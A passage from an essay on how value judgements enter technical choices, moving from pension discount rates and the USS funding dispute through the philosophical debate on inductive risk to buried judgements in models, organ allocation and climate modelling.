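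The discount rate on future hardship is a social discount rate, which climate economists use to compare damage decades from now with the cost of preventing it today. It is separate from the rate that values a pension. The usual formula is s = δ + ηg, where δ is pure time preference, the yearly reduction in how much people's welfare counts merely because they live later. The yearly growth in consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If δ is 1%, η is 1.5 and g is 2%, the social discount rate is 4%. A pension fund might also use 4%, but to work out how much it must set aside today to deliver a fixed sum later. Someone who sets δ at zero, because she thinks people born later matter just as much, can still value the $100,000 promise at $45,600 if safe bonds yield 4%. She needs δ and η only when she asks whether the taxpayers of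 2026 or of 2046 should carry the cost.

### What people would still dispute if they agreed on the odds

Suppose everyone involved accepts the forecast of a 7% average return with a standard deviation of 12 points, and that returns follow a bell curve. The table shows what happens to the $100,000 promise if the fund holds the same investments whichever discount rate it uses. The bad run is again an average return of 4.3% over 20 years, and the chance of doing that badly or worse is about one in six.

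| Discount rate | Paid in today | Chance that it is too little | Gap after a bad run | Left over if the fund earns 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $25,800 | 50% | $39,800 | $0 |
| 6% | $31,200 | 35% | $27,400 | $20,700 |
| 5% | $37,700 | 23% | $12,200 | $45,800 |
| 4% | $45,600 | 13% | $0 | $76,600 |

More research on markets wouldn't settle which row the trustees should choose. Putting $45,600 into matching safe bonds would bring the chance of a shortfall close to zero, but that isn't neutral either, because it charges today's taxpayers the most and gives up the likely gain.

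The trustees would still have to decide whether taxpayers, younger workers or retirees cover the gap after a run of poor returns. In much of the US the law protects retirees, so taxpayers and younger workers pay. Those who pay for losses don't necessarily receive the gains. Costrell and McGee note that when investments do well, politicians may improve pensions instead of cutting taxes. A taxpayer could therefore get a bad deal even if the investments were as likely to do well as badly.

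People would also disagree about how much risk one generation may place on another. The taxpayers of 2046 will include people who can't vote in 2026 and some who aren't born yet. One trustee may think a 13% chance of leaving them a bill is acceptable but a 50% chance is not. Another may point out that they will probably be richer, and could pay $39,800 more easily than today's taxpayers could pay an extra $19,800. Smetters and Biggs quote the economist Paul Samuelson, who accepted that patient shareholders usually win but asked whether the pleasure of winning makes up for a rare but very large loss. That question is harder when the people who benefit from lower contributions aren't the ones who bear the loss.

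Finally, they could disagree about whether the promise may be cut. If pensions can fall when investments do badly, retirees share the risk, and a higher discount rate is then correct by the economists' own principle that the rate should match the risk of the payment. Smetters and Biggs write that a somewhat higher rate might be justified for cost-of-living increases if the courts allow governments to reduce them. What the law allows is a matter of fact, but what it ought to allow and how far to use the freedom it leaves are value judgements.

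### The dispute over the British universities' scheme

These questions were central to a dispute that ran from 2017 to 2023 at the Universities Superannuation Scheme (USS), the UK's largest private pension scheme. About 340 employers, mostly universities, took part in the scheme. According to USS's *2026 valuation*, the trustee calculates the funding position and the overall contribution rate. A joint negotiating committee, where the employers and the staff union, UCU, both have seats, then decides how to split any change between employers and members, or whether to change future pensions instead. The trustee therefore chooses the discount rate, but a lower rate leaves the committee with a larger bill to divide.

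In Britain, the Occupational Pension Schemes (Scheme Funding) Regulations 2005 require trustees to choose their assumptions prudently, with a margin for adverse deviation where appropriate. Trustees could base the discount rate on the returns they expected from the scheme's own investments, on the yields of government and other high-quality bonds, or on both. The regulations therefore allowed the rates favoured by either side of the US dispute, and they did not set the size of the margin. If the best estimate of returns is 7%, a one-point margin lowers the discount rate to 6% and raises the cost of the $100,000 promise from $25,800 to $31,200. How large a margin to take depends on whether the trustee thinks it is worse to set the rate too high or too low.

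People disagreed about what the investments would earn, how far below that estimate to set the discount rate, how much the scheme should hold in shares, and how far it could rely on universities to pay more after poor investment returns (the strength of the "employers' covenant"). USS consulted employers on such matters in its *2017 Actuarial Valuation* (2017) and again before the 2020 valuation.

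The trustee valued the scheme as of March 2017 and found a deficit of £7.5 billion and a rise in the cost of new pensions. In a timeline, Universities UK, which represented the employers, attributes the rising cost to lower expected returns. In November 2017 the employers proposed to stop promising defined benefits for future service and pay into individual accounts instead. Members would then have carried the investment risk. UCU called strikes at 61 universities in February 2018.

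That April the two sides suspended the dispute and set up a Joint Expert Panel to review the valuation. According to the University of Cambridge, each side nominated half the panel, which had an independent chair. In September the panel recommended adjustments to the 2017 valuation, and the employers gave it conditional support. UCU's *USS dispute 2017-2020* quotes Jo Grady, the union's general secretary, as saying that the panel's two reports "have vindicated our position".

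The panel's reports didn't end the dispute. After a further valuation, as of March 2018, the negotiating committee settled in August 2019 on total contributions of 30.7% of salary, with employers paying 21.1% and members 9.6%. UCU wanted members to pay no more than 8%, and its members went on strike again in November 2019 and February 2020. By then the argument was as much about who should pay as about how much the scheme needed.

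The 2020 valuation also led to disagreement about caution. Michael Bromwich argued in Professional Pensions' *Prudence prevails in USS consultation* that it increased the scheme's prudence, perhaps unjustifiably, and so raised contributions. In April 2022 the employers pushed through cuts to future pensions. For each year of work, members now earned a yearly pension of 1/85 of their salary instead of 1/75, and the guarantee covered salary only up to about £41,000. The scheme also capped inflation increases at 2.5% a year. UCU's *USS benefits restored in full today* (2024) puts the average loss of guaranteed pension at 35%.

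The loss was uneven. Someone on £35,000 earned £412 of yearly pension for a year's work instead of £467, a cut of 12%. Someone on £60,000 earned £482 instead of £800, a cut of 40%, though contributions on the salary above the threshold still went into an individual account. Neither percentage includes the effect of the inflation cap.

A year after the cuts, the scheme was in surplus. The valuation as of March 2023 found assets of £73.1 billion against a liability of £65.7 billion. Urquhart reports in *USS consults on 2023 valuation assumptions* that the trustee had proposed "broadly the same methodology" as in 2020, so changes in method can't explain much of the turnaround. Interest rates had risen sharply in the meantime. The employers agreed to restore benefits from April 2024 and to make a one-off payment of about £900 million towards members' losses. Over 99% of the 19,000 UCU members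 who voted accepted the offer. UCU members had taken 69 days of strike action since 2018. The cost of current benefits was now 20.6% of salary.

This outcome doesn't prove that the trustee was wrong in 2020. A prudent trustee allows a margin for bad outcomes, so it should end up with more money than the scheme needs more often than not. But somebody has to fund that margin, and in this case part of it came from staff who worked between April 2022 and March 2024. The £900 million only partly compensated them.

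### Otsuka's case for pooling risk

The philosopher Michael Otsuka thinks that valuations like these rest on the wrong idea of a pension scheme. In *How to Pool Risks across Generations* (2023), he begins with someone saving alone, who might outlive the money or retire just after a crash. To be safe, this person has to move from shares into bonds as retirement approaches and then buy an annuity, which pays an income for life. That means giving up years of higher returns.

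People of the same age can do better by pooling their savings. In a tontine, the savings of members who die early go to those who live longer, so nobody needs an annuity, and the group can stay in shares until its members retire. A scheme that spans many generations can do better still, because new members keep joining and their contributions pay most of the pensions. The scheme therefore rarely has to sell shares in a bad market and can hold them permanently.

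Otsuka defends the transfers this requires as fair cooperation, in which age groups whose investments beat the expected return help those whose investments fall short. A young worker doesn't know which kind of group she will be in, so she has a self-interested reason to agree. He would let people choose once, at the start of working life, between the collective scheme and a private pot, with a heavy penalty for leaving later. Without the penalty, lucky groups would take their money out and the pooling would collapse.

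Otsuka sides with the actuaries on valuation and discounts at the long-run expected return on a portfolio made up largely of shares. In his *Replies to Barr, van Ewijk, Heath, Karnein and Schokkaert* (2025), he blames recent funding crises, at USS and in the Netherlands, on valuations tied to government bond yields. Yields fell for most of the time between the 2008–09 financial crisis and the 2022 inflation, which pushed liabilities up, while falls in share prices were brief. He argues that a valuation based on shares, with time to repair any shortfall, would have needed much smaller rises in contributions or cuts in benefits. The USS surplus of 2023 is consistent with this, but a few years of good share returns and rising yields can't show how the approach would perform in a long slump.

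Otsuka conceded some of his critics' objections. The philosopher Joseph Heath denies that such schemes pool risk across generations at all. He thinks members gain mainly because their contributions go into productive investment and the returns compound. Otsuka agrees that investment is important but replies that only a body that outlasts its members can safely hold so many shares for so long.

The economists Nicholas Barr and Casper van Ewijk pointed out that younger members overpay for their pensions compared with older ones. A contribution made at 25 has forty years to grow and one made at 60 has only a few, yet many schemes give the same pension for both. Otsuka would correct this by raising workers' accumulated pension rights by more than inflation each year. The economist Erik Schokkaert observed that people from poorer backgrounds tend to die younger and know this when they start work,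 so a pension for life is a worse bargain for them. Otsuka agrees, and relies on a basic state pension to make the package worth joining.

Barr raised the objection most relevant to the discount rate when he criticised schemes in which the employer carries all the financial risk. Otsuka accepts this objection. He would grant inflation increases, both to pensions in payment and to rights that workers are still building up, only if long-run investment returns were good enough. That concession brings him closer to the financial economists than his attack on bond-based valuations suggests, because their principle also supports a higher rate if the pension itself rises and falls with shares. Munnell likewise thinks that US plans would draw less criticism if they adopted rules for sharing losses.

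The argument from agreement is harder to make for new members, who don't know how markets will treat them but can see the state of the fund they are joining. A lecturer hired in 2019 knew that USS had a deficit and that contributions were going up. Joining meant sharing earlier members' losses, which a private pot would not have required. Pooling is easiest to justify to people who join before anyone knows who will lose, but in a scheme that never closes, most people join after that.

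In 2026 USS had the opposite problem. Its provisional valuation found a surplus of £16.9 billion and a funded ratio of 127%, and put the cost of new pensions at 16.4% of salary, against contributions of 20.6%, according to Pensions Age's *USS surplus more than doubles to £16.9bn in 2026 valuation*. The chair of USS, Kate Barker, asked universities to be clear about what they want to achieve and avoid (USS, 2026). Cutting contributions would help today's employers and staff, while keeping the surplus would protect later members if the scheme's finances worsened. In *USS Report SUCU July 2026* (2026), Sheffield UCU argues for keeping the employers' rate and aiming for a funded ratio of 110% to 115%, which on the July figures would still leave £7.5 billion to £10.6 billion to spend.

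The employers had also been considering something close to Otsuka's proposal. UCEA's *Preparing for the 2026 USS valuation* reports that a consultation that closed in March 2026 asked them about conditional indexation, under which inflation increases depend on the scheme's funding. Retirees would then bear part of the loss if investments did badly, and the trustee would have a reason to discount their pensions at a higher rate.

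## Inductive risk: why the cost of being wrong enters a technical choice

British trustees must often leave a margin for prudence. A trustee who does so sets the discount rate below the return she expects, because she thinks setting it too high is worse than setting it too low. Philosophers of science discuss this kind of reasoning in terms of inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Some of them argue that this risk brings moral judgement into work that looks purely technical.

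### The value-free ideal

They argue against the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether a scientific claim is supported. In *Hypothetical value judgements*, Schurz defends a version of the ideal and traces the modern dispute to 1913–17, when the sociologist Max Weber opposed professors who wanted to advocate social policies in their lectures.

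Defenders of the value-free ideal accept that values guide which questions scientists study, which experiments they reject as too cruel and what people do with the answers. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, adds that the ideal leaves room for epistemic values, such as explanatory power, which concern the pursuit of truth. Under the ideal, an actuary may study pensions because she cares about teachers, but her sympathy shouldn't affect whether she judges a 7% forecast to be well supported.

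Dressel discusses two reasons for wanting such a rule. First, people rely on science when they make their own decisions, so a scientist whose moral views shape a finding partly makes those decisions for them. Second, letting values shape a finding can lead to wishful thinking, since a claim isn't more likely to be true because it would be good if it were. Both can happen in pensions. A privately cautious actuary could raise everyone's contributions without telling them why, and a legislature that wants to improve benefits might persuade itself that 8% is a reasonable forecast.

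### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought the usual objections to the ideal of value-free science were weak. Critics pointed out that scientists choose their problems and have human prejudices. Defenders could answer that the choice comes before the science starts and that a better scientist would overcome the prejudices. Rudner therefore looked for a value judgement that even a perfect scientist would have to make.

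1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, in moral terms, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements in their work as scientists.

Rudner compares the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Suppose that tests make each claim 99% likely. A manufacturer might ship the buckles, but nobody should sell the drug, although the evidence is equally strong. How sure we need to be, he writes, "will depend on how serious a mistake would be".

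Statisticians make this decision when they choose a significance level, which is the chance they will accept of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. At the common level of 5%, they will make that mistake, on average, in one of every twenty tests where there is no effect. Rudner quotes a textbook of the time, according to which there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. He also wanted to know how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had asked the question that way.

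He didn't claim that scientists always notice when they make such judgements. He thought that those who refuse to think about them still make them, but haphazardly, and that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about the value judgements in their work.

The philosopher Carl Hempel named the problem of inductive risk. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) discusses in detail his 1965 essay, which lists four possible outcomes. A scientist can accept a true hypothesis, reject a false one, accept a false one or reject a true one. To choose a rule for accepting hypotheses, she has to decide how good or bad each outcome would be. Hempel also insisted that values can't support the hypothesis itself, so wanting a drug to be safe is no evidence that it is. Where accepting a hypothesis leads to no particular action, he thought the aims of science, such as building a reliable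 and extensive body of knowledge, could settle how to weigh the outcomes.

### Choices inside a study

Rudner and Hempel concentrated on the moment when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists also take inductive risks earlier, when they choose a method, record data and interpret results. Her example is research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats exposed to dioxin, and US regulators relied heavily on their findings about liver cancer in the females.

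Such a study needs a significance level. Henschen's *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* gives a simplified example in which 25 of 100 dosed rats develop cancer, against 15 of 100 undosed ones. If dioxin had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. A researcher would therefore conclude that dioxin causes cancer at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. According to Douglas, a strict level makes it more likely that regulators will be too lenient and people will fall ill, while a loose one makes it more likely that industry will pay for unnecessary controls. A larger study would reduce both risks, but even one with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

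The data also needed interpretation. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver at least three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and at the paper industry's request in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree on some slides and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their review. A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous than one who calls them all harmless. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally prevent this bias, but livers from the two higher dose groups showed visible signs of poisoning.

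Finally, the researchers had to decide whether dioxin has a safe dose. Rats on the lowest dose didn't have significantly more cancer than undosed rats. But each group had only 50 rats, so a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred would have added half a case on average, too few to detect. However, eight of the nine cancerous livers at the middle dose also showed signs of poisoning. If the poisoning caused the cancer, a dose too low to poison the liver might be harmless. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that didn't, such as the United States.

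Schurz thinks better methods can deal with these cases. He would mark the doubtful slides, leave them out of the statistics, and use more refined curve-fitting to look for a safe dose. But leaving out slides isn't neutral if most of the doubtful ones come from heavily dosed rats. Suppose 50 such rats include 15 clear cancers and 10 doubtful cases. The cancer rate is 30% if the doubtful cases count as harmless, 50% if they count as cancer, and 37.5% if the researcher drops them. Henschen suggests reporting the highest and lowest possible figures. Reporting this range is more honest than giving any single figure, but a regulator would still have to decide how to act on it.

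In a 2009 book, which Elliott (2011) quotes, Douglas distinguishes two roles for values. In a direct role, values are "reasons in themselves to accept a claim", and she rejects that role when scientists judge evidence. In an indirect role, values affect only how much evidence a scientist demands. She thinks moral values have nothing to contribute even in this role if a scientist is practically certain, or if a mistake would matter to nobody outside the field, as she thinks is true of some research on beams of atoms.

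### From rats to a rate of return

A trustee who sets contributions using a 6% discount rate is assuming that the fund will earn at least 6%. Her evidence is incomplete, and she could be wrong in either direction. Each percentage point by which she overestimates the return does harm a, mostly to later taxpayers, and each point by which she underestimates it does harm b, mostly to the people paying in now.

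Let F(r) be the probability, given her evidence, that the return falls below r. Now suppose she raises the discount rate r very slightly.

- If the return turns out to be below r, which has probability F(r), she has made an overestimate worse, at a cost of a per point.
- If the return turns out to be above r, which has probability 1 − F(r), she has made an underestimate smaller, which saves b per point.

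Raising the rate reduces the expected harm as long as b(1 − F(r)) is greater than aF(r). She should stop where the two are equal, and rearranging that equation gives

F(r) = b / (a + b)

Only the ratio of a to b matters, so she only has to judge how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose her beliefs about the return follow a bell curve centred on 7%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If she thinks the two errors are equally bad, then F(r) = 1/2 and the best rate is 7.0%. If she thinks overestimating is three times as bad, then F(r) = 1/4. A quarter of a bell curve lies more than 0.674 standard deviations below its centre, so the best rate is 7 − 0.674 × 1.5, or about 6.0%.

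We can check this result by comparing the average errors. At a rate of 7%, she can expect an average overestimate of 0.60 points, counting underestimates as zero, and an average underestimate of the same size, counting overestimates as zero. At 6%, the average overestimate falls to 0.23 points and the average underestimate rises to 1.23. If overestimates count three times as much as underestimates, the total harm is 3 × 0.60 + 0.60 = 2.40 at 7% and 3 × 0.23 + 1.23 = 1.92 at 6%.

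| How bad is it to overestimate, compared with underestimating? | Chance that the return is below the rate | Best discount rate | Present value of $100,000 due in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third as bad | 75% | 8.0% | $21,500 |
| Equally bad | 50% | 7.0% | $25,800 |
| Twice as bad | 33% | 6.4% | $28,900 |
| Three times as bad | 25% | 6.0% | $31,200 |
| Ten times as bad | 9% | 5.0% | $37,700 |

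The evidence is the same in every row. Counting a point of undercharging today's taxpayers as three times as bad as a point of overcharging them, rather than equally bad, raises the liability by about a fifth, or by 46% for a payment due in 40 years. The 7.0% row also rests on a value judgement, that the two errors are equally harmful.

Evidence still limits how far values can move the rate. If the standard deviation were only 0.1 points, a trustee who thought overestimates three times as bad would choose 6.9%. The standard deviation of 1.5 points covers only uncertainty about the fund's long-run average return. Including the luck of good and bad years over 20 years, with a standard deviation of 12 points in yearly returns, raises the total to about 3.1 points and lowers her best rate to 4.9%. The formula also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the error. If a large shortfall does disproportionate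 damage, for instance because a city has to close schools, her best rate is lower still.

The derivation also helps to separate Douglas's two roles. A trustee worried about this year's city budget may decide that overcharging today's taxpayers is three times as bad as undercharging them, which gives a rate of 8.0%. Her worry then has an indirect role, and its effect shrinks as the evidence improves. If she instead convinces herself to forecast 8% because the city can't afford a lower rate, her worry has a direct role, and even strong evidence need not change her mind.

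The final rate doesn't show which role her worry played. It also doesn't distinguish a trustee who expects 7% and fears overestimates from one who expects 6% and thinks both errors equally bad, since both would choose 6%.

### Reporting the odds instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, attacks Rudner's opening premise, arguing that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should say how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The evidence that it is safe might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not for vaccinating children. A single verdict on its safety would therefore serve either the doctor or the vet badly, but both can make the right decision if the scientist tells them how probable it is that the vaccine is safe.

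Pension forecasts also have several users. A city might use one forecast to set its contributions and to calculate the lump sum it offers a worker in place of her pension. If the rate is too high, the city contributes too little, later taxpayers must cover the shortfall, and the worker's lump sum is too small. People may reasonably weigh those harms differently, so a single cautious rate need not suit both purposes. An actuary who followed Jeffrey would report a forecast of 7%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and leave each user to choose a ratio of a to b.

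Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts the hypothesis that it is correct. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. Douglas objects that this answer starts an endless regress, in which each probability needs another to support it. Henschen doubts that the regress is endless in practice. A researcher can ask how likely it is that her statistical assumptions hold, and then how likely it is that the pathologists read the slides correctly, but after that she has nothing left to ask. Schurz says that a scientist can include her doubts about a probability in the probability itself.

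An actuary can include doubts about a pension forecast in the forecast itself, but this can change the best discount rate. Suppose the actuary can't tell whether the standard deviation is 1.5 points or 3 and gives each an even chance. For a trustee who thinks overestimates are three times as bad as underestimates, the best rate falls from 6.0% to 5.6%. This stops the regress, but the trustee now depends on the actuary's judgement that the two figures are equally likely, as well as on any choices the actuary made in the forecasting model.

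Jeffrey admitted that his view still needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that it didn't resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks list laws of physics without saying how probable they are. Critics also say that it excuses scientists too easily. Douglas argues that people treat what scientists affirm as authoritative and act on it, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their mistakes.

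The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended the ideal in a similar way. Ratti and Russo report in *Science and Values* that he thinks scientists can avoid value judgements by making "uncertainty explicit and articulating findings carefully". They can hedge a claim until the remaining doubt is too small to matter. For example, an actuary could say that the return will very probably be between 4% and 10%, which is about 95% likely on the beliefs above. People with quite different values could all accept that statement.

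The estimated range of returns implies that the $100,000 promise costs between $14,900 and $45,600 today, but a city treasurer has to pay a specific amount. The actuary could narrow the range to returns between 5.5% and 8.5%, which gives a cost between $19,600 and $34,300, but there is nearly a one in three chance that the return falls outside it. Choosing how wide to make the range therefore means weighing the chance of being wrong against the usefulness of the estimate. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that no formal method can resolve trade-offs of this kind, although they concede that some versions of the argument from inductive risk fail.

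Hedging improves published accounts. For example, the Los Angeles fire and police fund gives figures at three discount rates. But the fund still has to use one of those rates.

### Believing 7% and using 6%

Jeffrey thought that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. Levi, in *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962), thought that they could accept them without making moral judgements. He distinguished accepting a claim from acting on it in pursuit of some objective. In his view, a scientist who simply wants the truth can decide what to believe without considering what anyone will do with the answer.

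According to Henschen, Levi's truth-seeking scientist has no preference about which hypothesis is true and doesn't regard one error as more serious than another. Significance tests seem to violate this impartiality, because they guard more carefully against announcing a false effect than against missing a real one. Levi replied that a scientist whose test finds no significant effect should suspend judgement, which isn't an error. Her significance level then indicates only how cautious she is in her search for truth.

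Torsten Wilholt, a philosopher who supports the argument from inductive risk, considers this picture of pure inquiry unrealistic. Henschen largely agrees, but points out that the practical considerations that affect a scientist's beliefs needn't be moral. Physicists searching for the Higgs boson, for example, could set a high standard of evidence simply because a false discovery would have misdirected later research.

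Levi's distinction makes sense of the trustee who believes in 7% and uses 6%. She isn't being inconsistent, because one figure is her belief and the other is a policy for collecting money. His objection therefore succeeds for the forecast. An economist who asks what a portfolio will earn can aim purely at the truth, and with beliefs that follow a bell curve the natural answer is 7%. (If her beliefs were lopsided, the average and the midpoint would differ and she would have to choose between them, though perhaps not on moral grounds.)

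The objection fails for the contribution, which is an action with an objective. A pension board also can't suspend judgement in the way Levi recommends. If the trustees can't decide between 6% and 7%, they still have to collect contributions this year, and keeping last year's rate is also a choice.

### Advice that begins with "if"

Jeffrey wanted experts to report probabilities, but many people don't know what to do with a probability. Schurz wants experts to also explain what it implies for people with different values. Experts can do this without adopting any of those values by giving conditional recommendations of the form "if you accept this aim and these drawbacks, then do that".

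His example is an earthquake warning. Let p be the probability of a dangerous earthquake in the next few days, C the cost of leaving home for a while and D the harm of being at home when the earthquake strikes. Staying has an expected harm of pD and leaving has a certain cost of C, so staying is better only if C/D is greater than p. If p is 5%, a seismologist can advise leaving to residents who think being caught at home would be more than 20 times as bad as a temporary evacuation.

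He contrasts this with the Italian town of L'Aquila, where an earthquake killed more than 300 people in April 2009. In 2012 a court sentenced six experts and a government official to prison for giving the all-clear. The experts said they had only described the tremors as within the normal range. A revised judgment in 2014 acquitted them and convicted the official, who had told the media that there was no danger. Schurz thinks scientists shouldn't issue an all-clear, because a mother with children and a farmer with livestock may reasonably respond to the same risk in different ways.

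Schurz draws a similar lesson from the Covid-19 pandemic. In December 2020 a commission of Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, called a hard lockdown "absolutely necessary from a scientific point of view". He objects that facts cannot make a policy necessary without a view on how to weigh health against freedom. A year later the academy set out two options, which he considers a great improvement.

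The table of discount rates is a list of conditional recommendations. An actuary can say "if you think overestimating the return is three times as bad as underestimating it, use 6.0%" without having an opinion on which is worse. This is the most useful of the objections for a pension fund because it keeps the actuary's own values out of the advice and helps the trustees see what the uncertainty means for their decision.

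A table of rates for different cost ratios doesn't remove the value judgement, because someone still has to choose a row. In Schurz's earthquake example each household can choose for itself, but a pension board chooses one ratio for everybody, including taxpayers who haven't been born. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, uses this difference between private and public decisions in a revised defence of Rudner's conclusion. She also argues that advisers have to make value judgements because of the form in which they must communicate their results. An actuary whose client requires a single recommended rate, with no table, is in that position.

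### Where the argument stops

It isn't obvious that the argument from inductive risk refutes the value-free ideal, even if every expert behaves ideally. Dressel tests the argument on an imaginary scientist who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and cares most about advancing science. When she considers an uncertain step, such as adopting a new model, she goes ahead if the probability of getting true results is above a threshold. If a is the harm of wrongly going ahead and b is the loss from wrongly holding back, Dressel's threshold is a/(a + b). This is equivalent to the pension formula, with the threshold applied to the chance of being right. If a is three times b, the trustee relies on the claim that the fund will earn at least r only if that claim is at least 75% likely, which again gives a rate of 6%.

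Dressel then asks what should count as harm. He introduces a trade-off parameter, T, which runs from 0 to 1. The scientist weighs consequences for science by T and all other consequences by 1 − T, so at T = 1 she considers only the consequences for science. Nothing prevents her from choosing T = 1. Dressel concludes that the argument fails to show that scientists must make value judgements.

Dressel thinks the argument from inductive risk does better at showing that scientists sometimes shouldn't avoid value judgements. If two options are equally good for science, the scientist could toss a coin, but that would be wrong when one option is better for everybody else. Such ties may be common, since evidence often supports a range of probabilities rather than an exact figure. When one option is clearly better for science, Dressel thinks a perfect scientist should choose it, though he allows that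 real scientists may sometimes have reason not to.

Pension forecasts could easily produce ties. If the evidence supports average returns of 6.5% and 7.5% equally well, the $100,000 promise has a present value of $28,400 or $23,500. An economist writing about long-run returns can report that the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. Trustees have a different task, which is to set a contribution. A trustee who set T = 1 would have no basis for choosing one, because collecting $28,400 would advance science no more than collecting $23,500. Dressel's defence of the ideal protects the research behind the rate, but it gives a board no way to choose between the rates.

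Values affect a discount rate in ways other than inductive risk, which is hardly relevant to a safe bond yield. A trustee can look up the yield with little risk of error, so by Douglas's test moral values have little role in that step. Whether to set contributions by that yield is still a value judgement about who pays, even if nobody is wrong about the markets.

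## How a value judgement disappears inside a model

Trustees can publicly defend their choice of a safe yield or an expected return as the discount rate. But a newspaper may report only that the fund is 85% funded, and readers can't tell from that figure that someone decided how to divide a risk between the taxpayers of 2026 and those of 2046.

A value judgement like this affects who gains or loses, and evidence doesn't settle it. It is buried when the people relying on the output can't see that anyone made it, which depends on who they are. A member who reads the Los Angeles fire and police fund's annual report, with its three discount rates, can see that the surplus depends on the rate, but a voter who hears only about the surplus can't. Publishing the rate doesn't always reveal the judgement, because a 7% rate given in a footnote without comment looks like a fact about markets.

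### Bias, error, deception and convention

Bias is a systematic lean in one direction. A trustee who expects a 7% return but openly uses a 6% discount rate is deliberately leaning towards caution, and her judgement isn't hidden. An unbiased forecast of 7% can hide the judgement that shortfalls and surpluses are equally bad. Tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime are a harder case. Developers can't observe undetected crimes, so they usually count new arrests. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the tool will overstate that group's risk of crime, even if it predicts arrests perfectly. The same tool could result from a factual mistake, if its developer believed that arrests track crime equally well for everyone, or from a value judgement, if she knew they didn't but accepted the distortion because the data were cheap.

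A pension plan's reported liability can be the same whether it reflects a factual error or a value judgement. Suppose a plan assumes that its members draw a pension of $8,000 a year for 20 years, when recent data show 22. At a discount rate of 7%, its actuaries will put the cost of each pension at about $84,800 instead of $88,500. If nobody has noticed the new data, this is a factual error that the data can correct. If the trustees know about the data but put off using them because contributions would rise, they have decided who should pay.

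Deception needs someone who means to mislead. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* borrows an example from the philosopher Zina Ward, in which a politician who owns a nursing home company votes to expand health care for the elderly. He does it for the money but cites gaps in care. Voters can still see that he made a choice, and they can judge the reason he gave. A pension board that adopts a 7% discount rate to spare this year's budget and cites a consultant's forecast is harder to classify. The forecast may be sound, but taxpayers who take the rate for a forecast don't learn that the board has also decided whom to protect. A board that believed the forecast and never thought about who bears the risk would bury the same judgement without deceiving anybody.

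A convention is harmless when people need a common rule and have no reason to mind which one they get. A tie-breaker in liver allocation is a difficult case. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, ranks patients by a score each time it offers certain donated livers. Under its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), patients whose scores match to five decimal places are ranked by registration number. That rule could decide who lives, evidence can't show which tie-breaker is right, and few patients know about it. But hardly anyone would call it a buried value judgement, because no group of patients could say in advance that it works against them. The definition should therefore cover only choices whose effect on gains and losses somebody could foresee and object to. A limit on how many future years the score counts meets that condition, because young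 patients can foresee that it may count against them.

### Names, standards and defaults

The liver score also shows how a neutral name can bury a judgement. Before 2018, the local transplant centre received the first offer of a liver and gave it to the suitable patient in "greatest need", meaning the sickest, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's slides introducing the new scheme. Livers now go to the patient "most likely to benefit", according to NHS Blood and Transplant's public description, *National Liver Offering Scheme*. Need and benefit both sound like medical findings, but the change replaced the principle of helping whoever is worst off with that of getting the most extra survival from each liver. The scheme also defines "benefit" narrowly, counting time alive but not how good that time is. In pensions, "fully funded" similarly sounds as though the money is there, but it may mean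 an even chance that the money will be enough.

Professional standards can hide a value judgement even when everyone follows them correctly. An actuary who discounts a US public plan's pensions at the expected return, as GASB's rule mostly requires, can truthfully say that she only applied the rule. Anyone who checks her work will confirm that she applied it properly, but may never ask whether the rule favours one generation over another. But standards also limit how far each plan can choose a rate that makes its finances look better, and critics can argue about one rule more easily than about hundreds of valuations.

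People also inherit defaults that nobody around them chose. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* discusses a sleeping drug that regulators approved although the trials had ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. Women then took doses that were too high. The researchers had taken the male body as the standard, though they may have thought they were just keeping the trials simple. By default, many classification programs assign each case to whichever of two outcomes is more likely. This sets the cut-off at 50% and so treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. A language model also uses a default when it has to supply a missing discount rate.

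### Layers that nobody can unpick

The philosophers Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg described a problem that is harder to fix in *Value Judgements and the Estimation of Uncertainty in Climate Modeling* (2010). A global climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and calculates, step by step, how heat, air and water move between the cells. Most clouds are smaller than the cells, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas, which they adjust until the whole model gives realistic results. Over decades, different teams add modules for sea ice, soil or vegetation, and each team fits its module to those already there.

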